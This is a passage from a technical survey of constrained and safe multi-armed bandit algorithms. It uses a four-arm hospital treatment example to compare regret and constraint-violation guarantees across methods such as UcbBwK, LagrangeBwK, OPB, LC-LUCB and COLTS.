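| 10,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 1.4% | 0.394 |

At 1,000 rounds, the formula subtracts a margin larger than the whole budget, so the theory does not cover a trial of that size. In practice one would choose a smaller margin, but the proof would not cover it.

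UcbBwK achieves the same worst-case regret bound as PrimalDualBwK. Sankararaman and Slivkins also show that, if the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the mix falls short of the best average reward by ε or more in at most about K/ε² rounds, again ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. This bound holds for all ε at once. If each round is a different patient, it is more informative than a bound on total regret, because it limits how many patients receive a clearly worse mix. But the bound covers only reward, and a patient in an early round may also face a cost above the limit.

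### Why the best mix is hard to learn exactly

In an ordinary bandit, small errors in the estimated means stop mattering once the learner can tell which arm is best, so regret grows only logarithmically. With a cost limit, small errors continue to matter because the best proportions in which to play the arms depend on the exact means.

Suppose D's mean cost is 0.59 instead of 0.60. The best mix then contains 51.3% D instead of 50%, and its reward rises from 0.700 to 0.705. After 2,400 plays of D, the standard error of its average cost is still 0.01, so the learner cannot reliably distinguish the two cases. If it keeps the even mix and D's cost is really 0.59, it loses 0.005 per round. With more data, the likely error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but the resulting loss adds up over T rounds, which suggests a total loss of order √T.

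Sankararaman and Slivkins turn this kind of comparison into a lower bound. They take a problem whose best mix uses two arms and construct two versions whose mean costs differ by about 1/√T. Any algorithm has regret of order √T on at least one of them. Their theorem assumes a budget below one third of the number of rounds, so it covers a wide range of similar problems but not the four-arm example, which has a limit of 0.4. They prove the same kind of lower bound for problems with more than one limited resource besides time, even if the best behaviour in the original problem uses a single arm.

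They also show when logarithmic regret is possible. There must be only one limited resource besides time, and the best behaviour must use only one arm, possibly skipping some rounds. At a limit of 0.8, for example, D alone is best. A version of UcbBwK then has regret of at most the order of

Σₐ ln(KdT)/Δₐ,

where the sum runs over the other arms and Δₐ is the Lagrangian gap. The gaps are 0.7 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.3 for C, so C contributes most to the bound. If the best arm's cost is very close to the limit, the guarantee becomes weaker and depends on 1/Δₐ² instead. The learner does not need to know in advance whether the problem is an easy one, because the same algorithm keeps its worst-case guarantee.

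Skipping does not make the problem harder because the learner already knows what a skipped round earns and costs. If A is unavailable, the limit is 0.1 and the learner may skip rounds, the best behaviour is to play B half the time and skip the rest. The learner only has to find out that B is the right arm, and can then play it until the budget runs out.

Li, Sun and Ye also prove a logarithmic bound, without requiring a single best arm. Sankararaman and Slivkins object that this bound also depends on other quantities, such as the smallest positive probability in the best mix, and that the bound is at least √T whenever their own lower bounds apply. The two results are therefore consistent, but a bound that looks logarithmic in T can still be large for a given problem.

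### A queue of past excess cost

Solving a linear program in every round is easy with four arms but can be slow with many actions or contexts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, return to the primal-dual loop and combine it with high estimates of reward. They keep a running total Q of past excess cost, which behaves like a queue that grows when the cost is above the limit and shrinks when it is below. For a single limit, each round t has four steps:

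1. Calculate a high estimate r⁺ₐ of each arm's reward.
2. Play the arm with the highest r⁺ₐ − (Q/V)cₐ.
3. Set Q to max(0, Q + c − τ + ε), where c is the cost of the arm played.
4. Update the reward estimates.

The ratio Q/V is the multiplier λ. The values of V and ε change with t:

V = δ√(2t/3), ε = √(6/t).

δ is the amount by which some mix is known to stay below the limit, which is 0.4 for A in the example. The algorithm takes δ as an input but does not need the mix that achieves it. V corresponds to 1/η in the basic loop, so the step size shrinks as the run continues. The term ε tightens the limit, by 0.2 at round 150 and by 0.024 at round 10,000. This tightening is the pessimistic part of the algorithm, and it later removes the violation.

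When the queue Q is long compared with V, the learner chooses arms mainly by their cost and plays low-cost arms until the queue is shorter again. Q therefore stays of order √t. But Q is at least the sum of all past excesses plus all past values of ε, and the values of ε add up to about 4.9√t. The net violation is therefore at most Q minus 4.9√t, approximately, and this difference becomes negative.

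The four-arm example with known means and δ = 0.4 shows how cautious these settings are. The learner plays D once, then A for about a hundred rounds, then mostly B for about another hundred, before it starts to combine B and D. By round 10,000, the total cost is about 454 below the allowed 4,000, and the total reward is about 465 below the best possible 7,000. Because the means are known, the caution comes entirely from the tightened limit.

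Liu and colleagues prove that the regret grows no faster than √T up to logarithmic factors, and that the expected net violation is zero after a number of rounds that does not depend on T. For a single limit and δ = 0.4, the formula in their theorem gives a threshold of about 457,000 rounds. This is far more than the example needs, since its net violation disappears almost at once. The theorem does not bound the positive violation, which keeps growing because the learner still alternates between B and D.

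The main version of the algorithm assumes that the learner sees each arm's cost before choosing. This is realistic if the cost is, for example, the hospital bed that a patient will occupy, but not if it is a side effect. When the learner sees the cost only after playing the arm, an extension uses estimated costs to choose arms and update the queue. The extension assumes that mean costs are weighted sums of known features with unknown weights, which always holds for a finite set of separate arms. The regret is still of order √T, but the number of rounds before the violation reaches zero grows with T, in proportion to (ln T)².

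Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on four arms with mean rewards 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, mean costs 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, and a limit of 0.5. Its regret was much lower than that of an earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues, and both algorithms kept to the limit. However, every arm's mean cost is within the limit, so the learner can maximise reward without giving any up to meet the limit. In a more demanding test using a real dataset, the learner assigned patients to six hospital wards and earned a reward when a patient did not return within 30 days. It had to respect limits on capacity, fairness and nursing resources. In a representative run of 10,000 rounds, the three violations reached zero after 32, 50 and 54 rounds.

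*A Lyapunov-Based Methodology for Constrained Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Cayci, Zheng and Eryilmaz, 2021) uses a similar queue for problems with both a budget and an average limit. In its wireless example, each transmission uses energy, delivers data and may arrive late. The sender wants to deliver as much data as possible before the energy runs out, while keeping late packets per unit of energy below a limit. The paper's algorithm, LyOn, first plays every arm a set number of times. It then weighs each arm's estimated reward per unit of budget against its estimated penalty per unit multiplied by the queue length, with margins added to encourage exploration. For large budgets B, the regret is at most of order √(KB ln B) and the expected average penalty stays within the limit.

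In a simulation of LyOn with two arms, the first arm earns 2 units of reward and incurs 1.5 units of penalty per unit of budget, and the second earns 1 and incurs 0.5. If the average penalty is limited to 0.8 per unit of budget, the best policy spends 30% of the budget on the first arm and earns 1.3 per unit. Averaged over 10,000 runs, LyOn's reward and its division of the budget approached these values. When the limit was tightened slightly, the violation shrank towards zero as the budget grew. When it was tightened 30 times as much, the average penalty ended below the original limit for large budgets.

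### A game between two learners

The third design, LagrangeBwK, uses two separate learning algorithms that play a game against each other. Immorlica, Sankararaman, Schapire and Slivkins introduced it in 2019 for bandits with knapsacks. One algorithm chooses arms and the other sets the price of cost. With one cost limit, each round goes as follows:

1. The price-setter divides a total weight of 1 between cost and time. Let w be the weight on cost.
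2. The arm-chooser plays an arm, and both algorithms observe the reward r and the cost c.
3. The payoff is r + ηw(1 − c/τ), where η is a fixed scale.
4. The arm-chooser learns from the payoff as its reward, and the price-setter learns from it as its loss.

The weight on time does not change the payoff, because every round uses exactly its share of the available time. In the notation of the basic loop, the multiplier is λ = ηw/τ, so the optimal multiplier of 1 corresponds to w = 0.4 if η = 1 and to w = 0.2 if η = 2.

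Each arm's payoff shifts whenever the price does, so the arm-chooser needs an algorithm that can handle changing payoffs. A standard choice is EXP3.P, which gives more probability to arms with higher estimated payoffs but keeps trying the others. The price-setter's task is easier because, after observing r and c, it can calculate what any other division of the weight would have produced. It can therefore use Hedge, which raises or lowers the weight on each option according to its past results.

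The proof needs only that each algorithm has low regret in its own task. Take the four arms with η = 2, and let e be the sum of the two algorithms' average regrets per round. The best mix uses exactly the cost limit, so its payoff is 0.7 at any price, and the arm-chooser's average payoff cannot be much lower. The price-setter could have put all its weight on time, which would have made the average payoff equal to the average reward r̄. Therefore

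r̄ ≥ 0.7 − e.

It could also have put all its weight on cost. If the average cost exceeds the limit by v, this gives

r̄ − 5v ≥ 0.7 − e.

Exceeding the limit by v can raise the reward to at most 0.7 + v, because λ* = 1. Substituting this into the second inequality gives v ≤ e/4. The loss of reward and the excess cost are therefore small if both algorithms learn well. With EXP3.P and Hedge, e shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so the total regret and the net violation grow no faster than √T.

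Slivkins and colleagues added the scale η so that the method can continue for all T rounds instead of stopping when the budget runs out. They set η to 2/ζ, where ζ is the known slack of some mix as a fraction of the limit. If no mix has any slack, a different scale still works, but the bounds on regret and violation both weaken to T^(3/4). If the slack and the budget are large enough, slightly tightening the limit in advance reduces the violation to zero without changing the order of the regret.

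Their version also covers minimum requirements, such as a minimum return on investment for an advertiser bidding in repeated auctions. For these, the bracketed term in the payoff changes sign, so falling short of the minimum lowers the payoff. A play may also replenish a resource instead of using it up.

The proof treats the two algorithms separately, so a designer can replace either one. Slivkins and colleagues use this to handle contexts, such as a patient's age and medical history. An ordinary regression model predicts the outcome of each arm for the current patient, and SquareCB turns the predicted payoffs at the current price into probabilities for playing each arm. The price-setting algorithm has to run first because the payoffs depend on the price. The guarantee requires a type of regression model that can represent the true relationship, and contexts that are drawn independently from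 a fixed distribution.

### Finding the best mix with few samples

Sometimes the learner only has to recommend a good mix at the end, and its rewards during the test phase do not matter. Tang, Jain and colleagues fix the number of rounds and try to make errors unlikely. Das and Basu (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints*, instead fix the probability of error and try to stop as early as possible. The recommended mix must satisfy all the limits and earn within a tolerance of the best feasible reward, each with a failure probability of at most α.

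The tolerance is necessary because tiny errors in the costs can change which mix is best. In one example, the arms have mean rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and always playing the first arm is optimal. Changing a constraint by 0.005 shifts the optimum and increases the number of samples needed to identify it exactly to on the order of 40,000.

If the limits are known, an earlier result by Carlsson and colleagues gives a lower bound on the expected number of rounds:

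N ≥ H ln(1/(2.4α)), where 1/H = max_ω max_π min_μ′ Σₐ ωₐ d(μₐ, μ′ₐ).

Here ω is the share of rounds in which the learner tests each arm, and π is a mix it could recommend. The alternative mean rewards μ′ are those under which some other feasible mix would beat π by more than the tolerance. The KL divergence d measures how quickly samples distinguish the true mean from the alternative. The learner wants shares that quickly make even the most confusing alternative implausible. Reducing α from 5% to 1% raises the bound by about three quarters.

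In the four-arm example, one confusing alternative is that a mix of one third A and two thirds D earns more than half B and half D. The mix of A and D really earns 0.667. If the costs are known, the tolerance is zero and the rewards have Gaussian noise with variance 1, ruling out this alternative alone takes at least about 3,800 rounds on average at α = 5%. The most efficient way to do so is to play A in a third of the rounds, B in half and D in a sixth. A is not part of the best mix, but the learner still has to test it often because an arm outside that mix could belong to a better one.

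If the costs are unknown, the learner doesn't know which mixes to compare. Das and Basu use low estimates of cost to construct an optimistic set of feasible mixes. With high probability, this set contains all the truly feasible mixes, and it shrinks towards them as data accumulate. They then add the estimated constraints to the lower bound with Lagrange multipliers, which balance the need for data on which mix earns most against the need for data on which mixes are allowed. A new stopping rule ends sampling once both the rewards and the constraints are known accurately enough.

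The LATS (Lagrangian Track and Stop) algorithm inserts the current estimates into the relaxed lower bound, solves it for the best shares, and plays the arms to track those shares. The LAGEX (Lagrangian Gamified Explorer) algorithm treats the same problem as a game between a player that chooses the shares and an opponent that looks for the most confusing alternative. As α approaches zero, the number of samples that LAGEX needs approaches the minimum possible. The guarantee for LATS is weaker by a factor of 1 plus the ratio of the largest to the smallest slack in the constraints, so it is worst when some constraints leave much more room than others.

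In experiments on synthetic and real data, LAGEX needed the fewest samples of the algorithms that Das and Basu compared, and its sample count rose and fell with how hard the constraints made the problem. The guarantees of both algorithms apply only to the mix recommended at the end. A hospital using either could still exceed the limit during the trial, because the optimistic set initially includes mixes that exceed it.

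## Keeping every round within the limit

The learners in the last section use low estimates of cost, so they exceed the limit while they are still finding out which mixes are unsafe. A hospital that owes its first patients the same protection as its last needs a learner that uses high estimates and avoids any mix that might be unsafe.

### What a safe arm provides

A learner that knows nothing about the arms must assume that each could have a cost of 1, so no mix is certain to meet the limit in the first round. Waiting does not help, because the learner finds out about an arm only by playing it. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) describes an extreme case, the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one of two actions brings unlimited benefit, the other brings unlimited harm, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. The learner can only guess, so any useful guarantee requires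 a further assumption.

The usual assumption is a safe arm, whose cost c₀ is known to be below the limit τ. It might be a company's current strategy or a hospital's standard treatment. Conservative bandits also start from a known default, but use its reward as a floor. Here the safe arm matters because of its safety gap, τ − c₀, which is the room it leaves for trying other arms. If another arm's cost is at most u, and u is above the limit, a mix of the two stays within the limit as long as the other arm's share is at most

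(τ − c₀)/(u − c₀).

Suppose the hospital knows that A harms nobody but knows nothing about D. The cost of D might be 1, so D's share can be at most 0.4/1 = 0.4. Once the data show that the cost is at most 0.7, the share can rise to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If the hospital knew the true cost of 0.6, the share could rise to two thirds. Each play of D helps to justify playing D more often. C is feasible, but it would be useless as a safe arm because its cost equals the limit, which leaves no room for an arm that might cost more.

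### High estimates of reward and cost

Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, turned this idea into an algorithm called OPB (Optimistic Pessimistic Bandit). It is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. In each round, the learner takes three steps:

1. For every arm, calculate a high estimate of the reward, r⁺ₐ = average reward + ρ × margin, and a high estimate of the cost, c⁺ₐ = average cost + margin.
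2. Solve the linear program with these estimates, which gives the mix with the highest estimated reward among those with an estimated cost of at most τ.
3. Draw an arm from this mix, play it, and update its averages.

The margin after n plays is √(2 ln(1/δ′)/n), where δ′ sets how often the estimates may fail. The factor ρ ≥ 1 widens the reward margins relative to the cost margins. As when the means are known, the learner only has to compare single arms and pairs of arms.

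As long as the true costs lie below the high estimates, every mix the learner uses is within the limit. The published algorithm sets the margins to zero before the first play, which could make an untested arm appear to have no cost, so the calculations here treat its cost as 1 instead. With 10,000 rounds and a total failure probability of 5%, the margin is still 0.4 after 187 plays of D. If D's average cost is 0.6, its high estimate is still 1 at that point, and the learner keeps D's share at or below 0.4 in a mix with A. Bringing the estimate down to 0.7 takes about 3,000 plays.

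The next table repeats the earlier calculation for optimistic learners, this time with the high estimates of cost. The averages again equal the true means, and the learner knows A's reward and cost exactly. B, C and D have the same cost margin, but the reward margins are five times as wide.

| Cost margin | Mix the learner chooses | Its true mean cost | Its mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | B alone | 0.2 | 0.5 |
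| 0.1 | 75% B, 25% D | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 62.5% B, 37.5% D | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 52.5% B, 47.5% D | 0.39 | 0.69 |

The optimistic learner exceeded the limit by the margin, and this one stays below it by the same amount. Each unit of unused cost allowance would have added λ* = 1 unit of reward, so the loss in reward per round also equals the margin. Both learners approach an even mix of B and D, but early on this one loses reward instead of exceeding the limit.

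### Why the reward margins are wider

High cost estimates can exclude the best mix, and a learner with ordinary reward estimates may then never find it. Suppose B is unavailable, and the learner already knows C well but has never played D. The best mix is one third A and two thirds D, with a reward of about 0.67. With D's cost estimated at 1, the learner can include at most 40% D. If it also caps D's estimated reward at 1, that mix appears to earn 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, which is less than the 0.6 from C. The learner therefore plays C forever and never collects the data that would lower its estimate of D's cost. It would try D only if D's estimated reward were above 1.2. No arm can earn that much, but the excess makes up for the high cost estimate.

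The required width follows from comparing the best mix with a cautious version of it. Suppose the average margin of the arms in the best mix is 0.1. The average cost may be one margin too high, and the learner adds another margin, so it may estimate the best mix's cost at 0.6 instead of 0.4. Combining two thirds of that mix with one third A brings the estimate back to 0.4. The cautious mix really earns ⅔ × 0.7 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.53, or 0.17 less than the best mix. The reward margins have to cover this shortfall, but they apply to only two thirds of the mix, so they must add 0.25, which is 2.5 margins. One more margin covers the chance that the average reward is too low. In general, the factor must be at least 1 + 2(r* − r₀)/(τ − c₀), where r₀ is the reward of the safe arm. The learner doesn't know r*, so it uses the highest possible reward instead:

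ρ = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀).

With A as the safe arm and a limit of 0.4, this gives ρ = 5. Unless the estimates fail, the learner's mix then has an estimated reward of at least r*, so the learner's loss in each round is at most the amount by which it overestimates that reward. This amount is proportional to the margins, so the total loss is again of order √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors.

### What safety costs in reward

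Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret of OPB is at most of the order

(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) √(KT).

The ratio (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀) measures how much the safety requirement adds to the bound. For A it is 2 at a limit of 0.4 and 8 at a limit of 0.1. B earns more than A, but its ratio at a limit of 0.4 is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the bound is slightly worse with B as the safe arm. The 2020 version of the analysis used the factor 1/(τ − c₀), which at the same limit is 2.5 for A and 5 for B. In the later journal version, Pacchiano and colleagues changed the numerator to 1 − r₀, so the bound is now lower when the safe arm earns more.

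These are worst-case bounds, and the constants are large. For the four-arm example with a failure probability of 5%, the regret bound is about 295,000 over a million rounds. The best mix earns 700,000 over the same period, and playing A throughout would give a regret of 500,000. Over a hundred million rounds, the bound falls to about 5% of the best mix's reward.

If the hospital knows that A is safe but doesn't know its exact reward and cost, it can play A alone until it has good enough estimates of both. The regret of this phase is at most of order ln(T) × max{(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)², 1/(1 − r₀)}. The first term is 5 at a limit of 0.4 and 80 at a limit of 0.1. With several limits, the smallest safety gap determines the bound, so a large gap for nausea does not make up for a small one for fatigue.

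The lower bound shows that some of this loss is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues construct two problems that differ only in the cost of one arm, which is τ + 2G in the first and τ − G in the second, where G is the safety gap. The best mix in the first problem plays the safe arm two thirds of the time, but playing it even half the time in the second loses a lot of reward. The learner must therefore distinguish the two problems. With noise of variance 1, this takes at least 1/(4G²) plays of the uncertain arm on average, and each of these plays loses reward in the first problem. The minimum is 25 plays for a gap of 0.1 and 2,500 for a gap of 0.01.

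When T is large enough, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the larger of √((K − 1)T)/27 and (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²). If the gap τ − c₀ is as small as about 1/√T, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and learning in the usual sense is impossible. The bound is much weaker for ordinary gaps. In the four-arm example over a million rounds, it shows only that the worst-case regret must be at least 64, so the lowest achievable value could still lie anywhere in a wide range. It is an open question whether the square in the second term is necessary.

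Two sets of simulations agree with the theory. In random problems with 5, 10 and 20 arms and a safe arm with zero reward and zero cost, the regret of OPB rose as the limit fell from 0.8 to 0.5 and 0.2. The other set used four arms that Liu and colleagues later used too, and the best one had a reward of 0.7 and a cost of 0.2. Playing only this arm is optimal at limits of both 0.8 and 0.2, so the best possible reward is the same. But the regret was higher at 0.2, because the arm's cost equals that limit and a high estimate of the cost is always slightly above the limit. The extra regret came entirely from the time the learner took to establish that the arm was safe. The learner's costs stayed within the limit.

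### A limit on every arm played

OPB keeps the expected cost of the mix within the limit, but the arm the learner then draws may exceed it. In the first rounds, up to four patients in ten may receive D while its cost could still be 1. If the limit applies to each arm played, the hospital cannot give D to anyone until it knows that D is safe, and it can never learn this if results from the other arms reveal nothing about D.

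A learner can solve this stricter problem if actions resemble one another. Suppose the hospital can give any dose x of treatment D from 0 to 1, where dose 0 has the same effect as A, mean reward is 0.2 + 0.7x and mean cost is 0.6x. The learner knows that both are linear but doesn't yet know the cost of the full dose, which could be as high as 1, so the highest dose that is certain to be safe is 0.4. The first patients therefore each receive 40% of the full dose, whereas OPB would give the full dose to 40% of them. Small doses also provide information about larger ones, so the learner can gradually raise the dose to two thirds.

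The general condition is that the learner can choose any point on the straight line between the safe action and any other action. Pacchiano and colleagues use it in an algorithm called LC-LUCB, for problems in which each action is a list of d numbers and its mean reward and cost are weighted sums of them with unknown weights. The learner estimates the weights by regression, excludes every action whose high estimate of cost exceeds the limit, and plays the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. It again uses wider margins for reward. The regret is at most of order

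(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) d√T.

OPLB, the linear version of OPB, has the same bound, but it limits the expected cost of the mix and doesn't need intermediate actions. Its optimisation problem can be too hard to solve exactly. LC-LUCB is easier to run if the available actions form a finite number of lines from the safe action, since the learner only has to find the furthest safe point on each. For separate arms, OPB is better than treating each arm as its own dimension, because its regret grows with √K instead of K.

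If reward and cost are not linear, the learner may never be able to safely reach some safe actions, because the actions on the way to them are unsafe or give no information about them. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore give only a mix-level algorithm for the nonlinear case. Its regret depends on how many different actions the learner may have to observe before it can predict the others. Later researchers have extended the combination of optimism and pessimism to sequential tasks.

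Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis introduced Safe-LUCB in 2019 for linear problems with a limit on each action. It first explores actions already known to be safe, then expands the safe set and looks for higher rewards. The reward and cost depend on the same unknown weights through a known matrix, so measuring one also gives information about the other. The general regret bound is of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

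Moradipari and colleagues followed with safe Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling replaces the high estimate of reward with a random draw from the plausible values, so the learner sometimes tries an action because the draw favours it. The safe version uses a fixed high estimate of cost to decide which actions are allowed. The method requires the safe action to be the zero vector, with zero cost, and its regret bound is of order d^(3/2)√T/τ. In simulations with ten-dimensional actions, LC-LUCB had lower regret than safe Thompson sampling at limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, while satisfying the constraint. It also had lower average regret in randomly generated problems with five and ten dimensions, though each comparison used only ten runs.

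### Accepting a few violations

If the hospital has no safe arm, or can tolerate some early harm, it can limit each arm's cost without requiring safety from the first round. Chen and colleagues do this with a doubly optimistic rule for separate arms. The learner considers only arms whose low estimate of cost is within the limit, and plays the one with the highest estimate of reward. Unlike the optimistic learners in the last section, it chooses single arms and does not mix in an arm above the limit.

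In the four-arm example, D remains a candidate until its margin falls below 0.2. With the UCB1 margin, ruling out D takes only 230 more plays at round 1,000,000 than at round 10,000, which raises the total excess cost from about 92 to 138. C remains a candidate because its low estimate stays below 0.4, and the learner eventually plays it almost all the time. Both the regret and the total violation grow logarithmically, whereas the bound for OPB grows with √T.

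An arm with a cost of 0.41 is much harder to exclude. At round 1,000,000, excluding it takes about 276,000 plays, which together exceed the limit by about 2,760. The bound is still logarithmic, but only because its constant depends on how close the arms' costs are to the limit. The lighter penalty that Chen and colleagues give to small breaches makes this result easier to accept.

In linear problems, a learner cannot keep both regret and total violation logarithmic. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) cites a lower bound under which at least one of them must grow at least as fast as √T. The doubly optimistic method, DOSS, achieves order d√T for both. But to choose an action, it must search over all the constraint weights that the data still allow. This search is NP-hard, so no efficient general method for it is known.

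### Random draws for costs as well

Gangrade and Saligrama mainly aim to reduce the computation needed to make these choices. Their method, COLTS, adds random noise to the estimated weights for both reward and cost, then picks the best action as if the altered weights were true. If the original set of actions is defined by linear constraints, each choice is a linear program. Earlier methods that avoid violations solve harder problems with nonlinear constraints.

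For the method to explore properly, the noise must often make the true best action look both feasible and at least as rewarding as it is. If each constraint had independent noise, they would all need favourable draws in the same round. With an even chance for each, this would happen for ten constraints in only about one round in a thousand. COLTS avoids this by drawing one random vector, adding it to the reward weights, and subtracting it from the weights of every constraint, so one favourable draw helps with the reward and all the constraints.

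Noise alone is not enough, because the altered problem may have no feasible action, or its solution may be unsafe. The three versions of COLTS deal with this in different ways:

- S-COLTS needs a safe action. It moves the chosen action towards the safe one until even the high estimate of cost is within the limit, so with high probability there are no violations.
- E-COLTS needs some action to be strictly within every limit, but the learner does not have to know which. It adds a small amount of random exploration and accepts some violations.
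- R-COLTS needs only one feasible action to exist. It draws the noise several times in each round and uses the draw with the highest apparent reward.

The regret and total violation of R-COLTS grow no faster than d^(3/2)√T, apart from logarithmic factors. This bound is worse than DOSS's by a factor of √d, but R-COLTS avoids the NP-hard search. The regret of S-COLTS also contains the ratio of the safe action's lost reward to its safety gap, just as OPB's contains (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀). R-COLTS has no such factor because it can try an action without first proving it safe.

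### Limits on the realised cost

All the limits so far apply to a mean, although one patient's outcome can be much worse than the average. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, require each realised cost to stay within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. In their model, the learner sees a patient's features X and chooses a dose between 0 and 1. A known function g converts the dose into its strength, from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1, and the outcomes are

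R = g(dose) × (r(X) + noise), C = g(dose) × (c(X) + noise).

A higher dose therefore raises the average cost and also makes it less predictable. If κ measures the spread of the noise in the cost, a dose is safe whenever

g(dose) × (c(X) + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

Suppose a patient has mean cost 0.6 and mean reward 0.9 at full dose, with κ = 0.2 and a limit of 0.4. If only the mean cost has to meet the limit, the strength can be 0.67, which gives a mean reward of 0.6, but with symmetric noise the cost would exceed the limit half the time. Requiring the realised cost to meet the limit with 95% probability reduces the strength to 0.37 and the mean reward to 0.33. If the hospital knew that the noise was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, it could raise the strength to 0.43. The lower strength of 0.37 meets the requirement for any noise distribution with similarly light tails.

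The 95% applies to each patient, so up to 50 patients in a thousand could still exceed the limit. To make it 95% likely that none of them do, the hospital can divide the 5% risk among the thousand patients. The strength then falls to 0.27, and it would fall further in a longer trial.

Their algorithm, High-Probability Constrained UCB, replaces c(X) with a high estimate from regression. It gives the largest safe dose if the high estimate of reward is positive, and no dose otherwise. The designer needn't supply a safe arm, because zero dose has zero cost by construction and known bounds on the weights and features provide a positive first dose. With linear rewards and costs, the regret is at most of order d√T, times a factor that grows as 1/τ as the limit gets tighter.

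This guarantee depends heavily on the model's assumption that noise shrinks in proportion to the strength, g(dose). Dividing an outcome by g(dose) therefore measures the full-dose effect as precisely at a tiny dose as at a full one, so the learner can explore with almost no risk. Real measurement error would not disappear at low doses, so learning from them would take much longer.

In synthetic tests with 10,000 rounds and five random seeds, the algorithm exceeded the limit in about 0.02% of rounds. A baseline that limited only the expected cost exceeded it in 13% to 24% of rounds, with the highest rate at the tightest limit. Dragazis and Pacchiano acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the baseline was not designed to limit each realised cost. They also tested regret on battery data, with current as the dose, voltage change as the reward and temperature as the cost.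 They fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated that model as the truth, so the test does not show what happens when the linear assumption is wrong. They leave tests on clinical data to future work.

### Harm without an upper bound

Mixing in a safe arm works because costs have a known maximum. If D's worst possible mean cost were 100 instead of 1, its first share could be only 0.4%, and with no maximum, D could not be played at all. Liaw and Plaut study the case with no maximum. In each round, the learner sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. Committing earns at most 1 on average but can lose any amount. Harm counts as negative reward, with no separate cost limit.

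Abstaining is always safe but reveals nothing about what committing would have done. The learner therefore also needs to assume that committing is beneficial at one familiar input, the origin, and that the mean reward of committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Committing near the origin can then be only slightly harmful, while committing far from it could be disastrous.

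The learner has to take distance into account. If very distant inputs are common enough for the average distance to be infinite, a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Many bandit algorithms begin by trying every action once, so they fail here immediately. But even a cautious learner cannot always avoid large regret. Suppose every input lies at distance T. In one possible world, committing always earns 1, and in another it loses LT − 1. A learner that never commits misses a total reward of T in the first world, and a single commitment in the second loses almost LT. Every algorithm therefore has regret that grows in proportion to T in at least one of the two worlds.

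The proposed algorithm abstains whenever an input lies beyond a distance of about ln T. It divides the region within that distance into small cells and commits in each cell until the data show that committing there is harmful, then always abstains there. Over a million rounds, the radius is about 14, so with L = 1 a single mistake could lose about 14 on average. The algorithm limits the size of the harm but doesn't prevent it, because it still learns by trying inside the region.

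For inputs with n coordinates, the regret over T rounds is at most of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)), apart from logarithmic factors, plus T times the probability that an input lies outside the region. Over a million rounds, the first term is 10,000 for one coordinate and about 316,000 for ten. The algorithm must also be given L and the noise level, and the inputs must come independently from one fixed distribution. Liaw and Plaut note that no error in their model is irreparable, because any fixed loss becomes negligible over a long enough run. They suggest modelling irreparable harm, such as a patient's death, as a state that the learner can never leave.

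### What each method requires

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. G is the safety gap, and d is the number of coordinates that describe an action or, for the realised-cost method, a patient.

| Method | What must be known or true | Guarantee, with high probability | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPB | A safe arm | Every mix within the limit on average | (1 + (1 − r₀)/G)√(KT) |
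| OPLB | A safe action; linear reward and cost | Every mix within the limit on average | (1 + (1 − r₀)/G)d√T |
| LC-LUCB | As for OPLB, plus all intermediate actions | Every action's mean cost within the limit | (1 + (1 − r₀)/G)d√T |
| Safe-LUCB | Safe starting actions; a known link between reward and cost | Every action's mean cost within the limit | T^(2/3) |
| Safe Thompson sampling | Zero is a safe action; linear reward and cost | Every action's mean cost within the limit | d^(3/2)√T/τ |
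| Doubly optimistic, separate arms | Some arm is feasible | Total violation grows logarithmically | Logarithmic in T |
| DOSS | Some action is feasible; linear reward and cost | Total violation of order d√T | d√T |
| S-COLTS | A safe action; linear reward and cost | Every action's mean cost within the limit | (1 + lost reward/G)d^(3/2)√T |
| E-COLTS | Some action is strictly within the limits; linear reward and cost | Total violation of order d^(3/2)√T | As for S-COLTS, using the best such action, plus a term for exploration |
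| R-COLTS | Some action is feasible; linear reward and cost | Total violation of order d^(3/2)√T | d^(3/2)√T |
| High-Probability Constrained UCB | The dose-response curve; bounds on noise, weights and features | Each realised cost within the limit with probability 1 − δ | (1 + constant/τ)d√T |
| Abstention | Committing helps at the origin; L and the noise level | Never commits far from the origin | T^((n+1)/(n+2)) + T × probability of a distant input |

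The last column measures each method's regret against the best behaviour under its own limit, so it leaves out the reward lost because of the limit itself. For example, if each of the hospital's patients must avoid the side effect with 95% probability, only A qualifies. A learner could then have no regret and still get less than a third of the best mix's reward.

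## Rewards and costs that change over time

Every guarantee so far assumes that mean rewards and costs are fixed, but a treatment's side effects can become more common when a different group of patients starts to arrive. Bandit theory covers such changes with the adversarial model, in which rewards and costs may follow any sequence, whether or not an opponent chooses it, and a guarantee has to hold for every sequence.

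### Why hindsight is out of reach

The obvious benchmark is still the best fixed mix of arms whose average cost over the whole run is within the limit. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) proved that no learner can always approach this benchmark while also meeting the limit.

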